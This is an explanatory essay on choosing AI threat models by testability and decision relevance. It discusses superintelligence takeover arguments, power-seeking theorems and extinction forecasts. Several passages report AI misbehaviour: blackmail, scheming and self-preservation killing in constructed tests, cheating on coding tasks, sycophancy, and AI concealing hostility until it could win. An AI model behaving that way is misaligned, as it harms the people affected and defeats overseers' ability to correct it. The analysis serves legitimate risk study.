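# Which AI threat models should guide decisions: testable risks, intermediate capability and superintelligence

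## What makes a threat model testable, and what makes it useful for a decision

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, how, with what capabilities, and against which defences. The term comes from computer security, where engineers use threat models to choose between protective measures. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now build threat models for dangers as different as a criminal who uses a chatbot to write malware and an AI system that escapes its developers' control. The choice of threat model shapes which tests a company runs before releasing a system, which safety problems researchers work on, and which laws governments consider.

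Researchers and policymakers disagree about which threat models should guide them. Some plan for superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities that matter for power, including science and strategy. Others plan for systems near human ability, or for levels of ability that a test can measure, and some reject any scenario that nobody can test. This disagreement involves two separate questions: whether anyone can test the threat model, and whether any available action would change the outcome. People often answer one when asked the other.

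### The parts of a threat model

*Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), defines threat modelling as working out which security measures make sense in a particular situation, given the risks, the possible defences and the costs of both; by that definition, a list of possible threats is only an input to threat modelling.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the Forum's members, the large AI developers, build threat models. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as a cyber attack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI could help cause it. Or they may start from what a model can do and project how someone might misuse it. Either way, they aim for a scenario specific enough that they can list the tasks an attacker must complete and the capabilities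 that would help.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, gives a more explicit method. It divides a field of risk by actor, target and vector (the type of attack). In its cybersecurity example, the actors range from hobbyists to the most capable state hackers, and combining all the categories gives 560 possible scenarios. The paper discards most of these based on history and plausibility, since hobbyists, for instance, do not typically attack well-guarded defence targets. For each remaining scenario, it describes the chain of events from a model's capability to the damage. It then calculates risk by multiplying how often someone starts the chain, how likely the chain is to reach its end, and how much harm results.

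Experts estimate how risk changes with AI capability. For example, they estimate how likely it is that a crime group with access to an AI model could build a certain piece of malware, if a given task is the hardest one the model can reliably solve. They repeat the estimate for harder and harder tasks, using about five tasks for each number in the risk model. They also have to consider which defences would stay effective however capable AI models became.

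An unbounded-capability scenario leaves out that last consideration, because its author sets no limit on what the AI can do and so assumes that any defence applied after the AI is built will fail. The scenario still has an actor and may have a rough path to harm, but it has no stated level of capability and no list of defences that might hold, so an analyst has nothing to compare.

In the humorous column *This World of Ours*, Mickens (2014) divides all adversaries into the Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and everybody else. He recommends strong passwords against a vengeful former partner, and strong passwords plus some common sense about links in emails against organised criminals. Against the Mossad he suggests magical amulets, or faking your own death and moving into a submarine, and adds that neither will work. Someone who considered only the Mossad would have no reason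 to choose a good password, even though it would help against the other adversaries.

Schneier makes a similar point about America's National Security Agency, with one important difference. Encryption will not keep the agency out of a phone it has targeted, but it does protect everyone else from mass surveillance, because the agency can target only so many people. The defence works because even this very powerful adversary has limited attention. An author who describes an AI with no limits rules out such defences by assumption. That assumption may be right for some future system, but it needs an argument, and it is easy to make without one.

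### Three meanings of "unfalsifiable"

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this the mark of a scientific theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces the idea to a contrast he saw between Einstein and Freud. Einstein's theory implied that massive bodies deflect light, which was highly improbable by the physics of the day, and Eddington's observations in 1919 could have refuted it. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that would contradict Freud's theory. He also wanted theorists to agree beforehand on which observations would refute their theories.

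*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes predictions that superintelligence will kill everyone as unfalsifiable. But "unfalsifiable" covers three different complaints, and a threat model can be open to only one of them.

**No observation could count against the claim.** Someone might hold that a superintelligence can defeat any defence and, whenever a defence stops an AI, reply that it was not a real superintelligence. Popper thought Marxism had become untestable in a similar way, because it began with real predictions and, when they failed, its followers added new assumptions until the theory fitted the facts again. He allowed that unscientific theories may be enlightening. But no one can use a claim protected in this way to work out what to expect, which is a serious fault in a threat model.

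**No observation could count against the claim before the harm occurs.** One example is the claim that the first AI system able to seize power will do so. The claim is definite, because a system that had the ability and didn't use it would refute it. But people can make that observation only by building such a system and exposing themselves to it, and if the claim is true they may get no second attempt. The Frontier Model Forum lists something similar among the features that make a risk suitable for special precautions: the harm may be irreversible, and adequate warning signs are typically missing until it has fully occurred. The lack of an early test therefore follows from the kind of danger the claim describes. It is poor evidence that the claim is false and no evidence that it is true. Anyone who says the system would be harmless also has no decisive test to offer in advance.

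**Nobody has yet made the observation.** *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* gives the example of atoms, which for most of the theory's history were thought to be far too small to observe. That was a real weakness in atomism, but it would have been a mistake to class the theory with spiritualism. In AI the wait can be much shorter. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Nobody yet had a result showing whether a model could do the same to a properly secured network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from AISI, reported one in December. The new network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while GPT-6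 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do but leaves open what a member of the public could get them to do.

Wording can also decide whether a threat model is testable. Murray and colleagues complain that analysts who predict a "significant" rise in harm are hard to prove wrong. If an analyst predicts a tenfold rise in damages and the yearly figures do not change, something in the model clearly needs another look. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their own estimates are limited by how little data there is on harm traceable directly to AI. To see whether expert review would catch mistakes, they altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he reviewed the numbers carefully, but it is weaker evidence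 that the other nine were right.

A single contrary result is usually not enough to reject a threat model. Popper distinguished the logic of falsification, in which one genuine counterexample is enough, from the practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in practice, measurement error or biased observation can produce a false counterexample. For example, an AI model that fails a hacking test may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools.

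### What makes a threat model matter to a decision

A threat model is decision-relevant when taking it seriously would change which available action is best. A threat model might pass every test anyone can devise and still not be decision-relevant.

In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes an email from Aryeh Englander, then a graduate student writing a dissertation on how to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, which the field half-jokingly calls "p(doom)". Englander thinks this number matters only "as it relates to specific decisions". Someone who thinks the probability is very low may see no reason to restrict AI progress because of it, while someone who thinks it is higher will accept larger sacrifices to reduce it. In a comment under the post, Englander suggests first finding the probabilities at which the decision would change. If the choice would be the same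 anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and all the plausible estimates fall in that range, nobody needs a better estimate.

A formula makes the idea more exact. For an action A and a threat model M:

value of A under M = P(M) × [P(harm if M, without A) − P(harm if M, with A)] × size of the harm

Here P(M) is the probability that the threat model describes the real situation. The bracket is the drop in the chance of harm that the action brings about. If the bracket is zero the whole product is zero, however probable the threat and however terrible the harm. (The formula holds P(M) fixed. An action that also makes the threat model itself less likely, such as never building the system, earns extra credit for that.)

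The drop is an absolute difference, so the formula gives equal value to cutting the probability of doom from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90%, since both remove nine percentage points of risk. A comment in the online discussion *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* also argues that what matters is how far someone can move the probability, but it wrongly claims that both cuts multiply the expected value of the future by ten. Only the second does, by raising the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, while the first raises it from 90% to 99%. Applying the same reasoning to one more unit of effort gives what researchers call marginal impact.

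### An invented example: the hospital network

In this invented example, a hospital expects that criminals will use AI to attack its computer network next year, but does not know how capable the AI will be. At the low level, the AI exploits well-known flaws in old software. At the middle level, it combines several such flaws with mistakes in how the hospital set up its machines. At the extreme level, it discovers new flaws in whatever the hospital runs. The hospital can patch its software by installing fixes that the makers have already issued.

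| Capability of the AI | Probability | Chance of harm, unpatched | Chance of harm, patched | Value of patching (× size of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Extreme | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Patching reduces expected harm by 0.18 times the size of the harm. None of that reduction comes from the extreme level, even though that level accounts for about a fifth of the expected harm to an unpatched hospital (0.10 out of 0.49). A level can therefore account for a large share of the risk without adding to the case for a particular precaution.

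The company that built the AI has not yet released it, and could delay the release until defences improve. Suppose delay would cut the chance of harm at the extreme level from 1.0 to 0.5. The value of delay at that level is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05 times the size of the harm, before counting any benefit at the two lower levels. The extreme case is therefore relevant to the release decision, even though it is irrelevant to patching. It makes little sense to call a scenario relevant or irrelevant without specifying the decision.

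Englander's point about thresholds is clearer with some costs, which are also invented: £10 million for the harm, £0.5 million for patching and £1 million for delay. Patching lowers the chance of harm by 0.2 at both levels below the extreme one, so it is worth its cost as long as the probability of the extreme level is below 0.75. Delay, judged on the extreme level alone, is worth its cost only if that probability is above 0.2. Two people who put the probability at 0.1 and 0.3 would therefore both patch, but on this basis only the second would delay the release.

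For the most extreme scenarios, P(M) may be little better than a guess. The Frontier Model Forum says that estimates of frontier AI risk are mostly qualitative, and that the numbers that do exist often rest on expert opinion. But Marcus rightly points out that being unable to estimate a danger well does not protect us from it. A rough guess is also good enough if it is well above or below the relevant threshold. If the range of plausible values includes the threshold, the formula cannot settle the decision and someone has to use judgment.

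### Testable or not, actionable or not

Since testability and actionability are separate properties, all four combinations occur. "Actionable" here always means actionable for some stated decision.

- **Testable and actionable.** AI-run attacks on a company's network belong here. AISI can measure whether a model breaks in, and the company can repair its network in response.
- **Testable but not actionable.** Some developers publish their models' weights, the files that anyone needs in order to run the model. AISI measures how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones at cyber attacks; in its 2025 evaluations the lag was 6 to 10 months, and it has since narrowed. For the decision whether to release a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, the measurement comes too late. (For a hospital deciding whether to patch, it is very useful.)
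- **Not testable in advance, but actionable.** An AI might behave well for exactly as long as humans could still stop it. No observation of its good behaviour would rule this out before the harm, but a developer can still decide not to build the system, or to build it later.
- **Neither testable nor actionable.** Suppose that a superintelligence is already at large, erases every trace of itself and can defeat any countermeasure. Nobody could find evidence against this, and nobody could do anything about it if it were true.

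## The case against deciding on scenarios that cannot be tested

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay his firm Andreessen Horowitz published in June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked people who warn of an AI catastrophe for a testable hypothesis, an observation that would falsify it, and a way to tell when AI is entering a danger zone. He wrote that their usual reply was "You can't prove it won't happen!" That reply is worthless, because it would justify planning against anything. But someone can have a good way to identify a danger zone without knowing what would falsify the prediction of catastrophe. For example, a company can measure whether its model is able to break into networks long before anyone knows whether a model would choose to. Andreessen did not pursue this difference. He called his opponents' position "a conspiracy theory about math and code" and questioned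 their motives.

### What the theory predicts before superintelligence

The November 2025 essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu makes the same complaint and supports it with much more argument. It criticizes a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded the AI company Mechanize, and they wrote the essay partly in self-defence. Its first sentence is about critics who say that their work will destroy the world.

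They had money at stake. Mechanize builds simulated work environments and grading systems for training and testing AI agents, and its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google was discussing a deal for the company's technology and some of its staff. In September, Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google had completed the hiring deal, and Besiroglu and Erdil now work at Google DeepMind. This is a reason to check their argument closely, but it can't show that it is wrong.

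Yudkowsky and Soares predict that existing training methods will give an AI preferences that nobody can foresee and that are very unlikely to match ours. Many systems trained by those methods already exist, so Barnett and colleagues expect them to provide some evidence. They want a theory that has survived some test on weaker systems, though they admit it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

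They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make them friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with these developments all along. Popper objected to the same habit in Marxists. But this is a fault in the theorists, and some people with similar theories do commit to dates. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a conversation between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects people to lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. If human researchers are still doing much of that work in 2030, his forecast will look bad.

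Such a forecast, though, tests only the speed of AI progress. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the superintelligence view into three claims: AI will soon automate its own development, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically soon after that. Evidence will bear on all three within years. None of them is about what goals the resulting systems will have, and the objection that the view can't be tested is strongest on that point.

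Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its aims, because its developers kept training it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply with an analogy to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

The analogy is a bit unfair, since nobody trained the coworker by rewarding displays of generosity, but it has some merit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secretly hostile AI would reveal itself in one conversation in a million. It would get through ten million conversations undetected only about once in 22,000 tries, so ten million clean conversations would be very strong evidence against hostility. But an AI that never revealed itself until it could win would always produce the same clean record, so the record would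 be no evidence at all. It is hard to believe that today's models, which make plenty of mistakes, could hide hostility without ever slipping. The sceptics therefore have a good argument about current systems, but it gets weaker as the imagined system gets more capable.

### The dispute over six cases of misbehaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems, in an online appendix to their book. Barnett and colleagues count six items:

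- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote worms (self-spreading malware) and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic, flattering its users, after an update.
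- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of "alien drives" predicts exactly this, and that we would see the opposite if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person. They add that the behaviour is rare, since most chatbots are no more antisemitic than most people.

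The cases are poor evidence either way on whether the drives are alien, because a model learns from human writing and even a very strange aim would probably produce human-looking behaviour. They do count against the idea that making AIs nice is easy, because no developer wanted a chatbot that praised Hitler. They are also examples of misalignment in the usual sense, which requires only that a system pursue aims its developers did not intend, however familiar those aims are. Human-like drives are also not very reassuring if they resemble Hitler's. Barnett and colleagues do have a reply, which is that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent and so ought to accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. That is reasonable if the AIs resemble decent humans, but the list of cases gives no assurance that they would.

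The sceptics' own position also contains a tension. They say that the theory makes no predictions about current systems, but also that it would "most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, that we rarely if ever catch them doing so, and that the six cases point to the opposite conclusion. If so, the theory is testable and the evidence so far counts against it. Perhaps they mean that the theory is testable as Yudkowsky and Soares state it but becomes untestable in the way those two defend it. That would be a fair criticism, and the remedy is for both sides to say in advance what they expect the next models to do.

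### Getting safer by trial and error

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong because they compare it to evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction and produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think the comparison fails. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter of the network directly, which is more like the way a brain learns. They therefore think training produces what it aims for, just as a child raised where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very likely come to condemn it too.

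The difference is real, but it doesn't settle the matter. Training corrects what a system does on the training examples, and several different aims can lead to the same behaviour there. Thorstad, himself a sceptic, describes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) an agent whose parameters gradient descent also controlled directly. The agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also picked up the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

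The sceptics' best evidence is the history of technology. Cars, planes and electricity became safer because engineers released versions, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares say this method fails for superintelligence, because engineers can test their ideas only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas must then work the first time on one that could. Barnett and colleagues question why the line between these two stages should be so sharp. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down yet can't take over the world, and say AI systems will pass through a similar middle range in which people can observe problems and correct them. On a smaller scale, OpenAI's models already became much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which they attribute to OpenAI releasing the models, observing problems and patching them.

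All of that experience comes from failures that people could see and survive. Investigators can study a crashed plane and change the next one. Like the claims of Yudkowsky and Soares, the claim that iteration will keep working on AI able to take over is a prediction about systems that don't exist. No result from GPT-5 could test it. Even if progress is gradual, there will still be a first critical try, the first time safety methods must work on an AI able to take over, when failure could not be corrected. Gradual progress gives engineers more practice beforehand, which helps to the extent that the lessons carry over.

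Paul Christiano invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, so he has seen iteration succeed first-hand. He expects that fixing the ways models game their training will help for the next few generations, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is one expert's judgment, and nobody can test it in advance either.

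Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found the same pattern across a whole debate. They used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The speakers mostly disagreed about forecasts and causation, and seldom about present facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They differ over how fast capability will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy says there is no second chance, while LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they always have.

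Erdil's own forecasts have moved since the essay's argument took shape. A 2025 interview that he and Besiroglu gave to Patel opened with why artificial general intelligence would take another three decades. By November 2026, his median date for the full automation of work was 2040, though the two milestones differ slightly, so the comparison is approximate. In his conversation with Kokotajlo, as Patel records, he also gave a 10–20% probability to a "software-only singularity" in the next three years, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much, without extra hardware, that about ten years of progress happens in six months. He still thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a plan that makes sense. The essay's case for iteration relies on a long period of intermediate capability in which to observe and adjust, and in a software-only singularity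 much of that period would pass in months.

The essay's practical advice is to concentrate on risks with direct precedents in existing systems, such as sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to score it. This is a sensible way to find problems that can be measured and fixed now. It is less helpful for judging which future risks are plausible, because what counts as a precedent depends on how it is described. People can see Claude Opus 4's blackmail either as a precedent for an AI turning on the people in charge of it or as a model acting out a story. A danger that requires abilities no system has yet won't have a close precedent under any description.

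### Whether capable agents would seek power

Sceptics need not wait for evidence to attack the reasoning behind a scenario. Many scenarios of AI takeover rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so that AI systems with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad finds three claims inside this idea, each stronger than the one before:

1. *Goal Realization*: power would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
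2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad says people usually argue for Goal Realization and then rely on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would help him with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

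AI could be misaligned without causing a catastrophe. For example, an AI that likes people to drink slightly too much green tea is misaligned. A catastrophe requires an AI that hardly minds disempowering humanity, or that wants something else enough to do it anyway. Thorstad doubts that training will go so badly wrong in systems that have learned from nearly all human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

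That result is weaker than it looks. It shows what a model will say about a hypothetical case, and the models that chose blackmail or killing in Anthropic's tests could presumably have explained why those things are wrong. An agent can understand morality and not act on it. (Those tests were artificial too, so they don't show what a model would do when the stakes were real.)

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI will seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, treats the world as a finite set of states, each carrying some reward for the agent. The power of a state s is then

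Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where V\*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much future rewards count, and E is an average over the rewards the agent might turn out to have. A state has a lot of power, in other words, if an agent there could do well whatever it wanted. The theorem says that if one state opens up all the futures that another does, and possibly more (after relabelling), it has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among states. Shutdown is a single state with no exit. Most shufflings therefore favour avoiding it.

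Thorstad gives an example in which an agent values shutdown at 3, each of two states in a room on the left at 2, and each of two states in a room on the right at 1. This agent shuts itself down. If shutdown swapped values with one of the states on the right, the agent would go right instead. But an agent acts on the values it has, and counting the ways to shuffle those values doesn't show which ones training will produce. Similarly, robbing an old lady would be better than helping her across the street under the opposite values, but that doesn't mean someone who helps her was merely lucky to avoid having them.

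Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. With enough states in Dreamland, the theorem implies that going there is optimal under most shufflings. If real agents would do that, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. Thorstad is inclined to think that clever agents would instead see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to how they would treat shutdown. Avoiding shutdown is also far from disempowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues offer that further step only as a conjecture.

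These objections work against the theorem as a forecast of behaviour, but they weaken the general worry less than they might seem to. Thorstad's reply about shuffled values assumes that training environments are reasonably good and that the agent learns morality well from them, which is again a prediction about systems beyond any yet tested. His third claim is also about "a wide range" of agents, whereas the version of the argument he starts from, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, says only that some misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. A single such system would be enough if nothing could stop it, so how much his criticism should lower anyone's probability of takeover depends on whether people or other AI systems could.

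### Probabilities of extinction

A sound argument that AI might cause extinction would not show how likely that is, and some sceptics think nobody can say. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) review the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it.

One way to estimate a risk is to use past experience. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar drivers whose accidents are on record. Forecasters of AI extinction have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

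A well-tested model of causes can also support an estimate of a risk's probability. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between an asteroid's size and how often one that size hits Earth. AI has no such relation to extrapolate from, because the outcome depends on technology and government.

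That leaves the forecaster's judgment, and forecasters differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with experience and training in forecasting, put it at 0.38%. The AI experts' upper quartile was 12%, at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

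Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whom to trust on rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and only slightly, so luck affects their scores far more than this difference does. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, it would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Those figures are so large partly because the two are forecasting different events. If both forecast the same events, their luck would mostly cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. The conclusion still holds, because nobody makes that many comparable forecasts.

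Molly Hickman replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and had earlier worked at the institute that ran the tournament. She mainly argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much.

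She also thinks that numbers show where two people differ. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another at 10%. After a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, the first would raise their estimate to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%, because the first had given such an attack only a 1% chance and the second had expected it. The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times this person's original estimate. This error helps her case, because nobody could have caught it if the first person had just said "very unlikely".

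Hickman's evidence that such forecasts are accurate is less convincing. Metaculus put the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and about 70% on 11 February 2022, while some newspapers predicted that it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. But wars have many precedents, and this question had an answer within months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, and they would also use it for AI milestones such as benchmark results and economic effects. Hickman says that much of the value for policymakers lies in identifying the precursors of a catastrophe. The two sides mostly agree on what forecasters can usefully do next year.

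They disagree more about what a government may do in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants to restrict AI has to justify the probability estimate behind the restriction. They also warn against reasoning like Pascal's wager, in which a large enough harm justifies action however small its probability. This is a principle about legitimate government more than a finding about risk. Someone who thinks companies need permission to expose others to danger would put the burden of proof on the companies, and the lack of a reliable estimate would then count against building the system.

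Englander's point about thresholds also applies to the tournament. The median forecasts of the AI experts and the superforecasters are both high enough to justify a measure worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, but they fall on opposite sides of a 1% threshold. The measure's effect is harder to estimate, as one reader pointed out under the essay. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody intervenes, but AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what people want is also part of making it a good product.

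Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Another reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also be good ones if the risk is high. In the hospital example, patching passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Delaying the release fails it when judged on the extreme level alone, although, of the two measures, only delay reduced the harm at that level.

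## The case for planning around superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president, thinks the whole world needs something like the delay in the hospital example. It wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Barnett and colleagues criticized. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), a much shorter essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger, makes the case independently.

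Proponents of planning around superintelligence argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that training doesn't reliably give it the goals its developers intend, that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to take control, and that humans would lose the resulting conflict.

### From human ability to a conflict with people

Human brains have limits that computers don't. The birth canal limits brain size, and it can't widen much without making walking difficult, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. MIRI's example of what can follow is AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human, without studying human games. Other skills may take longer, because many real tasks lack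 Go's clear measure of success to learn from. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI will run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but deny that these will happen to lie near the human level, and it is hard to see why they would.

MIRI expects a very capable AI to pursue its goals persistently, because finishing a long task requires getting around obstacles. Stockfish, the leading chess program, always plays to win and changes its plan when an opponent blocks it. An AI that managed an engineering project for years would need the same persistence, and that persistence would be dangerous if the AI had the wrong goals.

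MIRI thinks a superintelligence would probably have the wrong goals. Developers adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well, but they can't check what goals lie behind that behaviour. Part of the problem is *outer alignment*, choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue. MIRI considers *inner alignment*, getting any chosen goal into the system, more fundamental. It compares training to teaching a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns what happens when it attacks, but doesn't come to share your wish to stay alive.

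Barnett and colleagues reject this account of training, and people who take the danger seriously also disagree about how hard the problem is. The Bayesian Investor blogger, reviewing MIRI's essay, was about 70% confident that the basic ideas needed for alignment already exist and that much of the remaining work is telling the good ones from the bad. Yudkowsky also thinks alignment is possible, and wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. So the disagreement is largely about whether researchers would recognize a working method before they had to rely on it.

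People would be in the way of an AI with an unintended goal, because they could switch it off or change the goal, and either would make the goal less likely to be achieved. More resources and control would usually make it more likely. Thorstad objected that power can be useful to an agent without the agent going so far as to disempower humanity. MIRI answers that nothing would hold back an AI that was indifferent to people. Such an AI might use our air, water and food for something else, or remove us because we could build a rival. It might also kill us by accident, if its machinery multiplied until the heat and waste made the planet uninhabitable.

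Some optimists reply that a superintelligence would gain from trading with us. By Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can benefit from trade with a weaker partner. But comparative advantage didn't keep people using horses once they had cars, and MIRI points out that it doesn't protect the weaker partner when the stronger one would gain more by taking what it wants.

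That is a good reply if the AI is indifferent to people. But an AI with even a moderate concern for them might hold back, so someone who expects training to instil that much concern has little reason to accept MIRI's conclusion about control.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, though they don't claim to know how. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* they explain why, using chess as an analogy. An amateur can easily predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves, since anyone who could predict them would play at least as well as Stockfish.

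Chess ratings make this more exact. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, the standard formula for the player's expected score in one game, counting a draw as half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports a personal rating of about 1100 and gives 3549 for Stockfish 14. With a gap of 2,449 points, titotal should expect to score about one point in 1.3 million games. TechSpot puts modern Stockfish nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, so he should expect roughly one point in a hundred games. The Elo formula is crude for gaps this large, as titotal notes, but Stockfish would undoubtedly win a match against either player.

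The formula doesn't include openings or tactics. It works because thousands of past games connect ratings to results, and because the players start with equal forces under fixed rules. People have never fought a superintelligence, so there are no results to extrapolate from, and the two sides wouldn't have equal forces or fixed rules.

People would start with the armies, factories and power stations, and skill can't make up for every material disadvantage. The chess engine Stockfish could never win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. MIRI replies that people will give a superintelligence the resources it lacks. A superintelligence buried underground with no network connection would be harmless but useless, and companies are building AI to use it. This is plausible, but it means the outcome depends partly on what people choose to connect it to.

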